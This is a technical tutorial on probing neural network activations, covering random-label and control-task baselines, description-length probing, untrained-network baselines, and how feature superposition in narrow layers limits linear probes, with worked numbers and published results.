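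A probe on 2,048 units can fit any labelling of 100 examples (see the section on fitting), so a training accuracy of 100% is no evidence about the concept. With 200 examples in a layer of 16 units, a probe can perfectly fit only about 2 × 10⁻³⁷ of the possible labellings. A perfect fit there would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, though perhaps only through a spurious correlation. An imperfect fit is harder to interpret, because a least-squares probe on 16 units with Gaussian activations would get about 62% of 200 random labels right on its training examples.

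Real activations are often not in general position. For example, some units may never become active, and some inputs may give identical vectors. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are then separable and that the exact number is harder to determine. If the activations span only r dimensions, r should replace d in the formula.

Manifold capacity extends this idea from points to clusters, such as all activation vectors for true statements and all those for false ones. Suppose that P clusters remain separable after projection onto a random subspace as long as it has at least about N* dimensions. The capacity is then α = P/N*. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate N* without fitting a probe:

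$$N^* = \mathbb{E}_t\,\|\Pi(t)\|^2$$

Here t is a random Gaussian vector, and Π(t) is the nearest point to t in the cone of non-negative combinations of the vectors yᵢhᵢ. If each cluster is a single point and the P points are perpendicular, Π keeps the positive coordinates of t and sets the negative ones to zero. Each coordinate contributes 1/2 on average, so N* = P/2 and α = 2, which matches Cover's result.

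Chun and colleagues gave a language model logic problems with up to 31 steps. At a middle-to-late layer, the capacity for a step's result peaked just before the model wrote it, fell afterwards, and rose again when a later step depended on it. Linear probes stayed accurate long after the capacity had fallen, so capacity adds information about how strongly the activations separate a concept at each moment. But capacity isn't tested on held-out data, so it should also be compared with the capacity for shuffled labels. Chun and colleagues used 256 problems, and 256 perpendicular vectors would give N* = 128 for any labels.

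### Random labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy on the training set then shows how much the probe can memorise. Accuracy on held-out examples should be at chance, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the activations.

A score above chance on shuffled labels usually means the researcher used the test set to make a choice, such as which layer to report. With 200 balanced test examples, the standard error at chance is 3.5 percentage points. If a researcher tests 24 layers and reports the best, the best score will average about 57% by luck, assuming the layers' errors are independent. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high the best score can get by chance.

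Giving all frames of a video the same random label can reveal whether a probe succeeds by recognising the source of its examples. If frames of one video appear in both the training and test sets, a probe that recognises the video will score above chance on the held-out frames. Shuffling the labels of individual frames would not reveal this, because recognising the video doesn't help predict a label chosen separately for each frame.

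### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied the same idea to words. They probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors, for part of speech, using about 40,000 training sentences in which annotators had given each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test sets was labeled an adverb.

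A probe can learn this only by identifying the word from its activations and memorising its tag. It can then get test words right if they also occurred in training, but for new words it has to guess. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Setting | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
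|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and multilayer probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the multilayer probe was much better at memorising random tags. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech non-linearly. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, and Cover's theorem suggests why. A hyperplane with 1,024 units and a bias can separate half of all labellings of 2,050 points, and the 2,000 most common words make up most of ordinary English text.

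Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, slightly increased the linear probe's selectivity but not the multilayer probe's. Early stopping had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10, so that it computes all 45 scores from 10 weighted sums, increased selectivity more, as did giving the multilayer probe a small hidden layer. An L2 penalty helped only within a narrow range of strengths. Training on fewer sentences also helped, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn real parts of speech than to memorise random tags.

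Choosing a penalty in the usual way, to close the gap between training and test accuracy, doesn't ensure selectivity. Most test words also occur in the training set, so a probe can memorise their tags without showing signs of overfitting.

Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task gave each distinct word one of three rules, so that it always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the real task, at 92.3%, but it reached 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Learning one of three rules per word is easier than learning one of 45 tags, so selectivities for different concepts are not directly comparable.

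Comparing the selectivity of probes on different layers needs similar care. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first recurrent layer to 96.6% on the second, but the probe's selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 because accuracy on the control task fell by 6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe there relies less on word identity. This is plausible, but the higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents part of speech better.

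Results from Wang and colleagues show two ways selectivity can mislead. Selectivity was negative throughout the training of both Pythia models for two of their grammatical concepts, the length of a word's link to its parent and its depth in the sentence's tree, because word identity was easier to decode than either concept. Selectivity still rose steadily, so the probes were picking up more of the concept as training went on. When they probed for statistics of word sequences, no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probes could not predict unseen sequences and had negative R², and subtracting this negative score pushed selectivity above the real probe's own score. A control task measures memorisation only if the inputs that share a label appear in both sets.

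A pretrained network may provide features that help a probe learn random labels, so control accuracy depends on both the network and the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges another assumption behind control tasks, that the network itself contributes nothing to learning these labels. Its probe prompts the language model for the answer instead of adding a classifier. This probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Selectivity would therefore rank it as the worst probe in the study, which contradicts the study's other tests.

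### Control labels for other shortcuts

Researchers can design a control task for any shortcut they can label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes one for position. Its probes take an activation vector from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether copying that vector into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early positions, so a probe could predict well from position alone.

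One of the study's two controls gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes everything else that could predict success. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the shuffled controls' by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, so position alone can't explain their scores.

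The same method works for photographs. Suppose 90% of road scenes and 10% of other scenes contain a car. After the researcher shuffles the car labels within each type of scene, a probe that only detects roads still scores 90%. If the probe trained on the original labels scores 92%, information beyond the type of scene adds only 2 points to its accuracy.

Standard control tasks do not catch probes that rely on spurious correlations. A car probe that actually detects roads can be highly selective, because roads do not predict the control task's random labels. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Shuffling labels within groups helps only with correlations that the researcher has thought of and labelled.

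### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture and the input. Probing the raw input shows how much of the concept was readable before the network did anything. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, report both baselines for ELMo. In the untrained version, they kept the trained word vectors but replaced all weights above them with random matrices. These are the accuracies of their non-linear probes, using the first recurrent layer:

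| Concept | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Semantic role | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Relation between two entities | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For grammatical relations, the trained layer beats the word vectors by 13.1 points, and the random layer accounts for 9.4 of them. The random layer still mixes in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can use. For phrase types, it accounts for only 1.7 of 10.5 points. A researcher who compared the trained layer only with the word vectors would overestimate how much training helps the probe with grammatical relations.

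An untrained network can also match a trained one because its activations make individual words easier to identify. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. On the control task, they reached 75.7% on the untrained layer and 65.2% on ELMo's. Individual words are a strong clue to part of speech, so the similar part-of-speech scores do not show that ELMo's second layer learned nothing.

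Some input baselines need no activations. For subject-verb agreement, Wang and colleagues predicted whether a verb would be singular or plural from the word just before it, choosing the form that followed that word more often in the training set. This was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common form overall. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore have learned little beyond what can be predicted from the preceding word.

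Pimentel and colleagues express the input baseline in bits. They replace the activations A with a simpler function of them, c(A), such as the identity of the word. The gain is the additional information in the full activations:

$$G = H(C \mid c(A)) - H(C \mid A)$$

BERT's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. For English parts of speech, BERT gained 0.41 bits over vectors that initially encode only the word's identity, but only 0.16 bits over fastText. It beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages tested. For grammatical relations, it beat fastText in all 11, by 0.05 bits in Turkish and 0.55 in English. Most words have a usual part of speech, so predicting it is a weak test of whether a network uses context.

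A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, while a pooled layer may have 2,048, so a probe on the pixels has far more weights. For a fairer comparison, the researcher can add a second input baseline by projecting the pixels onto 2,048 random directions, which gives both probes the same number of weights. As when comparing layers, each baseline needs its own rescaling and penalty. The researcher should also repeat the untrained-network baseline with several random seeds. The same baselines apply to an untrained small chess agent and to AlphaZero, which later sections cover.

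If a probe on the trained network does much better than both baselines, training made the labels easier to predict from the activations. But if the labels mark images of cars, training may have made roads easier to detect rather than cars, and the network may not use the information the probe detects.

### Random directions

Random directions show how much accuracy a probe can reach without fitted weights. The researcher draws the weight vector w at random, uses the training examples to choose only the sign and the cut-off, and repeats this many times.

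The expected accuracy has a simple approximation. Let each class mean lie at distance m from their midpoint, and let V be the variance within each class, summed over all units. In a layer of width d, a random direction picks up about 1/√d of the distance between the means, and the noise along it has a standard deviation of about √(V/d). The two factors of √d cancel. If the noise is Gaussian and spread over many directions, the average accuracy for two equally common classes is

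$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{m}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The concept's share of the total variance is m²/(m² + V). Random directions average 53% accuracy when this share is 1%, 60% when it is 10%, and 75% when it is 50%.

In tests of a method that looks for a direction separating true from false statements without using labels, random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. A fitted probe with 80% accuracy on those datasets would be 30 points above chance but only five points above this baseline. A high baseline means that the classes differ greatly in their activations, but it doesn't show whether the concept or something that accompanies it causes the difference. Random directions also can't show whether a probe has memorised its training examples, because they aren't fitted to any examples.

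A concept with several directions should be compared with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the loss gradients concentrated on a concept's k directions, then divided the result by k/d, the share that a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures on average.

### Description-length probing

Accuracy after training doesn't show how hard it was for the probe to learn the labels. Voita and Titov measure this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. This is almost zero when p is close to 1, and one bit when p is 1/2.

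The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost also has to count. The online code handles this by training the probe in stages:

1. Put the examples in a random order and divide them into blocks. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100% of the data.
2. Send the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Train a probe on all labels sent so far. The receiver has the same labels and activations, and can train an identical probe.
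4. Use this probe to encode the next block, then return to step 3 until all labels have been sent.

If n₁, …, n_S are the points at which the blocks end and pⱼ is the probe trained on the first nⱼ examples, the total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}} \log_2 p_j(y_i \mid h_i)$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels for a concept that is either present or absent, and compare it with a control task:

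| Block | Concept, bits per label | Control, bits per label | Concept, total | Control, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 60 | 140 |
| Last 600 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 120 | 180 |
| All 1,000 | | | 330 | 510 |

By the last block, the two probes are almost equally good. But the control labels take 180 more bits to encode, mostly because the probe needs more examples before it can predict them.

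Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution. If α is the prior distribution of the weights θ and β is their distribution after training, the length is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\,[B(\theta)]$$

Here B(θ) is the number of bits needed to send all the labels using a probe with weights θ. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the weights from the prior. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits to send. With a prior that favours small probes, this method also removes unnecessary units. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, a probe that began with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for parts of speech, but 272 and 260 for the control task.

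The table shows accuracy and online code length for these tasks. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: part of speech | Accuracy: control | Code: part of speech | Code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First recurrent | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second recurrent | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

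On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random control tags than on real ones. A word vector is the same in every sentence, so it determines the control tag but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The code for the real tags was still 43% shorter. Across 10 probe designs, the probe was sometimes more accurate on the control tags and sometimes less, but their code was always longer. Code length also consistently distinguished the two recurrent layers, whereas which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed.

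The two codes usually agree, but they give opposite results on the task of predicting whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On ELMo's second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits) than for the random one (65). Code length also grows with the number of examples and depends on the type of probe, the prior and how the data is split into blocks, so it is most useful for comparing labels or layers under identical conditions. The online code is easier to use because it only requires refitting an ordinary probe about ten times.

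### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of choosing a probe for its selectivity. If H_q(C | A) is the probe's cross-entropy in bits, then

$$I(C;A) \;\ge\; H(C) - H_q(C \mid A)$$

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A better probe therefore always gives a better estimate of the information in the activations, and restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. On this view, there is no distinction between a probe learning the task and a layer encoding it.

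Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control tasks. A control task gives every word one fixed tag, although real words are ambiguous, so a lookup table can solve it. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words that way.

Pimentel and colleagues also dispute Hewitt and Liang's examples. The multilayer probe often labelled singular proper names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it had combined separate cues for plurals and names in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so a simpler one is more likely to mislead.

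Pimentel and colleagues' argument is correct if the goal is to estimate information. But they also prove that BERT's vectors preserve all the information in the sentence, so we would learn nothing specific about BERT from a perfect estimate. Hewitt and Liang start from almost the same fact, that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input, and conclude that researchers need to measure the probe's own contribution. Pimentel and colleagues also want probing to measure ease of extraction, and they accept that better representations should make probes easier to learn.

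Description length is one way to measure this, and it addresses the complaint about memorisation. A probe can still memorise words, but the bits needed to do so are counted. A concept that really does consist of a long list of exceptions will correctly have a long code.

Linear probes are used to find what a weighted sum of activations can predict, so the type of probe is already fixed. It makes sense to choose the penalty that gives the highest accuracy on the concept and to report selectivity alongside that accuracy. Choosing the penalty to maximise selectivity could favour a probe that predicts the concept less accurately, just because its accuracy drops even more on the control task.

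### Interpreting the results

| Result | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on training examples, at chance on held-out ones | 100 random labels in a layer of 2,048 units | The layer is wide enough to separate any labelling. |
| Above chance on held-out examples with shuffled labels | 57% for the best of 24 layers | The researcher probably used the test set to choose the layer or penalty. |
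| Nearly as accurate on the control task as on the concept | One hidden layer on ELMo: 97.3% and 92.8% | The probe can memorise labels for individual inputs. A simpler probe, or test words absent from training, would be more informative. |
| More accurate on the control task than on the concept | Length of grammatical links in Pythia | The input's identity is easier to read than the concept. The concept may still be partly decodable. |
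| Similar accuracy on both, but a shorter code for the concept | ELMo's word vectors: 173 and 302 kilobits | The concept follows a pattern that the probe can learn from fewer examples. |
| Trained and untrained networks about equal | Part of speech in ELMo's second layer: 96.6% and 96.3% | Accuracy gives no sign that training helped. Selectivity or code length may still differ. |
| Untrained network well above the input | Grammatical relations: 90.3% and 80.9% | The architecture makes the concept easier to read, even with random weights. |
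| Random directions well above chance | 75% on some sets of true and false statements | The classes differ greatly in their activations, because of the concept or something that accompanies it. |
| Trained network well above the untrained one and the input | Type of phrase: 86.4%, 77.6% and 75.9% | Training made the concept, or a feature correlated with it, easier to read. |

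## Small, compressed networks and random negatives

A linear probe that separates a concept from random negatives in a large network may do much worse in a small one, even if both networks represent the concept. One likely reason is interference between features. Random negatives lack the concept but contain many other features, and in a layer with few units, those features' directions overlap more with the concept's direction. In some negatives, the overlaps add up to a score as high as a typical positive's.

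### Interference in a narrow layer

Suppose a layer of width d stores each feature j along a direction aⱼ of length 1, and zⱼ is the feature's strength in a given input. If the concept is feature 1, a probe along the concept's own direction has the score

$$h = \sum_j z_j a_j, \qquad a_1 \cdot h = z_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} z_j\,(a_1 \cdot a_j)$$

The term z₁ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The remaining sum is the interference.

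If the directions are random, each overlap a₁ · aⱼ has mean 0 and a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.18 for 32 units and 0.03 for 1,024. An input without the concept might have 20 other features active at strength 1. In the 32-unit layer, if 12 of them raise the score and 8 lower it, the interference is about 4 × 0.18 = 0.71. This is above 0.5, the cut-off halfway between absent and present, so the probe gives a false alarm. The chance that 12 or more features raise the score is about 25%, the same as the chance of 12 or more heads in 20 coin tosses. In the 1,024-unit layer, at least 18 of the 20 features would have to raise the score just to reach the cut-off, and the chance of that is 0.02%.

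When k features with random signs are active, their interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). If the interference is roughly Gaussian, the probe misclassifies a share Φ(−0.5√(d/k)) of the inputs that contain the concept and the same share of those that don't. The table uses k = 20. Its last column gives the probe's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, when the concept occurs in 1% of inputs.

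| Layer width d | Standard deviation of interference | Error rate | Precision at 1% frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.79 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 64 | 0.56 | 19% | 4.2% |
| 128 | 0.40 | 10% | 8.1% |
| 256 | 0.28 | 3.7% | 21% |
| 512 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 64% |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.02% | 98% |

The choice of negatives matters because only features that vary between examples cause errors. A feature that is active in every example adds a constant to every score, which the probe's bias cancels. If all the examples come from similar scenes, so that 15 of the 20 other features never change, the standard deviation falls to √(5/d). The error rate then drops from 26% to 10% at 32 units, while at 1,024 units it was already close to zero. A narrow layer should therefore lose more accuracy on random negatives than on negatives that resemble the positives.

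At any width, random negatives are also easier in one way, because a probe can reject them for lacking something that usually appears with the concept, such as a road. This advantage may outweigh the interference.

The calculation assumes that the probe uses the concept's own direction, the directions are random, the pushes have random signs and all features are equally strong. The error rates depend heavily on how strong the concept is relative to the other features. If it is twice as strong, the halfway cut-off moves to 1 and the error rate at 32 units falls from 26% to 10%.

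### What fitting can recover

A fitted probe's direction can differ from the concept's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, along which the feature moves the activations, from its probe vector, the weights used to read it. A feature's probe vector needs to have little overlap with the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors may overlap with one another.

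For example, suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A probe along (1, 0) gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "happy". Garg and colleagues show that a feature's probe and representation vectors can differ far more than this. In one of their constructions, the two can have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, while different features' representation vectors have similarities of about 0.9. Such constructions need long vectors, because a feature's probe and representation vectors must be nearly identical if no vector is much longer than 1. An L2 penalty keeps the probe's weight vector short, so it limits how much interference a fitted probe can cancel.

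In a layer of 32 units, a probe can respond to the concept and be perpendicular to at most 31 other independent directions. If the layer stores no more features than it has units, and their directions are independent, a fitted probe can remove all the interference. With more features than units, it usually cannot. If m random directions are active equally often and with random signs, the best linear probe reduces the variance of the interference from k/d to about

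$$k\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

for m greater than d. With 20 active features in 32 units, the error rate falls from 26% to 19% if the layer stores 64 features, but only to 25% if it stores 320. Fitting helps most when the layer stores only slightly more features than it has units.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares the best linear readout with readouts along the features' own directions. When the directions of m features are spread as evenly as possible across d units, the best readout's squared error is m/d times smaller, which is ten times smaller for 320 features in 32 units. Its weights point in the same directions as the features and are only scaled down, by a factor of d/m. This doesn't help a classifier that fits its own cut-off, because rescaling the score doesn't change how well it separates the classes.

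Better arrangements of the directions would not help much either. The squared overlap between two features, averaged over all pairs, is at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}$$

For 1,000 feature directions in 32 units, the mean squared cosine similarity between pairs is at least 0.0303, and random directions average 0.0313. Training can still distribute this overlap unevenly, so that some features have much less interference than others.

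### Toy models and favoured features

Elhage and colleagues studied how networks distribute this overlap in their toy models of 2022, which Shi and colleagues review. Each toy model compresses a list of feature values f into fewer units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of W are the features' directions. After training, some features had a dimension to themselves, others shared dimensions, and the model did not represent the rest. Features shared dimensions more often when they were rarely active. When features shared dimensions, their directions often formed regular shapes, such as an opposite pair, a triangle or a pentagon.

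A feature's capacity measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum includes i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others, 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. The capacities of all features add up to at most d. If the directions have length 1 and k of m features are active, chosen at random and with random signs, the variance of the interference for feature i is about (k/m)(1/Cᵢ − 1). A feature with a capacity of 1 therefore has no interference, however narrow the layer is.

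Scherlis and colleagues analysed a related toy model mathematically. In the best solution, the features that matter most to the loss each have their own dimension, less important features share dimensions, and the least important are not represented. Making a layer narrower may therefore leave some concepts as easy to read as before and remove others entirely. In a chess network, a concept that decides games is more likely to stay readable than one a researcher chose out of interest.

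An opposite pair also shows why the choice of probe score matters. If one unit outputs h = f₁ − f₂, and each feature is independently present with probability p, a linear regression on this unit explains only half of the variance of f₁, whatever p is. A decoder that outputs ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂ is wrong only if both features are present, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score need not mean that a feature is absent. This is true for explained variance, but a linear classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 is also wrong only when both features are present, which is 1% of inputs if p is 0.1. Classification accuracy is therefore the fairer measure for a concept that is either present or absent.

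Most of these models have independent features, whereas real features often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar models to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The directions for related words formed clear clusters with 200 units and weaker ones with 800. Penalising large weights during training restored the clusters. In a model with 1,000 units, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as "December". This overlap helps reconstruction because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas.

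With clusters of this kind, a probe in a narrow layer has more trouble with hard negatives than with random ones. A "Christmas" probe would do well on random passages, few of which mention December, but give false alarms on passages about December that never mention Christmas. The calculation with random directions is therefore a poor guide for concepts that have many closely related concepts.

### How wide a layer must be to read every feature

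The argument so far concerns one concept. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for probes to read all m of its features when at most k of them are active at once. They divide the linear representation hypothesis into two conditions. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of representation vectors, h = Az. Linear accessibility means that every feature i has a probe vector bᵢ whose score is within a fixed error ε of the feature's true strength:

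$$|b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \varepsilon$$

A layer can satisfy linear representation without linear accessibility. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of signals with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements, show how much this matters. If the decoder may be non-linear, about k log(m/k) units are enough to recover every feature exactly. The decoder looks for the set of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed activations. Linear decoding needs close to k² units instead of k, apart from logarithmic factors:

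| Decoder and guarantee | Number of units, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, correct for every input | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear, correct for every input | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |
| Linear, correct with high probability for any one set of active features | k log m is enough |

The k² log m bound comes from random directions. Suppose each entry of A is +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and each feature's representation vector is also its probe vector. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any score. The probability that a given overlap exceeds ε/k is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k²). Once d reaches a large enough multiple of k² log m, this probability is so small that all pairs of features can stay within the limit at once. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with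 the number of units, which supports the idea of superposition.

Proving that linear decoding cannot do much better is harder, because the probe vectors may differ from the representation vectors. The argument supposes that d is too small and constructs an input on which some probe fails:

1. Arrange the overlaps bᵢ · aⱼ in an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each probe responds to its own feature. Its rank is at most d.
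2. A theorem by Alon states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, the matrix must therefore contain an overlap larger than ε/k. The same holds for the part of the matrix that belongs to any group of m/(4k + 1) features, so every such group contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how few lines such a graph can have, implies that at least one probe has large overlaps with 2k other features.
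4. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active shifts the probe's score by more than ε, although its own feature is absent.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to classification, where a feature is either present or absent and each probe's score only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off. They also show that a bias and an increasing activation function do not lower the bound, so it applies to logistic probes.

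Step 4 needs an input in which k features all push the same way, and such inputs may be very rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a preprint from September, drops the requirement that the probes succeed on every possible input. He fixes any one set of active features and draws the directions at random. The k pushes then mostly cancel, and their sum grows like √k instead of k. Keeping √(k/d) small takes a number of units proportional to k, while keeping k/√d small takes a number proportional to k². Without other noise, the probes read all m features to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

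$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

For 10,000 features, 20 of them active, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this gives about 2,300 units. The corresponding formula in the proof by Garg and colleagues gives about 74,000. Either number would be enough, but fewer units may also work. Vompa checked his approach in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 units, and found that a Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. The guarantee requires the directions to be random and independent of the feature strengths, so it does not cover clusters like those in the word models.

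Reading every feature at once is much harder than reading one. At 1,024 units, the probe in the earlier table is wrong on about 0.02% of inputs. If the layer stores 10,000 features and each has a probe this accurate, about two probes are wrong on an average input, and the layer fails the strict requirement on most inputs. A concept with its own dimension needs only one unit, however many features share the rest. The bounds therefore limit how many concepts can all be read from a small layer, but they don't determine whether a particular concept can be read.

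### Evidence from trained networks

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained linear probes on language models of different widths. They trained the probes to tell prompts describing positive emotions from prompts describing negative ones, and tested them on emotions left out of training. The probes were clearly more accurate on models with more than about 2,000 units per layer. But the models also came from different families and differed in overall scale, so the narrower ones may have represented emotion less well for reasons unrelated to interference. The study also used prompts describing the opposite emotion as negatives, rather than random text.

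Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, kept more of the conditions fixed. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, whose layers have 1,024 units, and their students had the same 24 layers but different widths. For each of six concepts, they collected 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative texts from The Pile, a large general collection, averaged the activations of layer 12 over each text and fitted logistic probes. The table compares probe accuracy on the teacher and on the narrowest student, starting with the largest fall:

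| Concept | Teacher, 1,024 units | Student, 128 units | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 96.5% | 94.1% | −2.4 |
| French | 99.4% | 98.9% | −0.5 |
| Medicine | 97.6% | 97.1% | −0.5 |
| Law | 97.8% | 97.4% | −0.4 |
| Questions | 74.0% | 75.0% | +1.0 |
| Code | 84.0% | 86.9% | +2.9 |

Probe accuracy for each concept differed by an average of 1.27 percentage points between the teacher and the narrowest student. The rises and falls nearly cancelled, so mean accuracy was 91.6% in both. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the student reallocated its capacity between concepts, but sampling error could explain most of the changes, since each test set had 800 texts. Only the fall for sports exceeds two standard errors. The probe's error rate there rose by about two thirds, from 3.5% to 5.9%. On the students with 768 and 1,024 units, the probes stayed within one point of the teacher's accuracy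 for every concept except questions, where they did 1.9 and 3.1 points better.

The narrow student was clearly a worse language model. Its predictions diverged from the teacher's by 1.320 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.586 for the student with 1,024 units. Sarkar and Deka also estimated the number of features in the teacher using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many rarely active directions. At layer 12 they found about 28,700 features, with about 220 active at once. By their estimate, a layer of 128 units can represent only 3,446 of them, so the student had to lose the other 88%.

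With 220 active features, the formula for random directions of equal strength predicts an error rate of 35% at 128 units and 14% at 1,024. The probes for French, legal text and medical text had error rates of 3% or less at both widths, so the formula greatly overestimates the interference for these concepts. One reason is that the features varied widely in strength. Many features may also support the same broad concept, as Sarkar and Deka point out, so a probe can still detect the concept after the network loses most of them.

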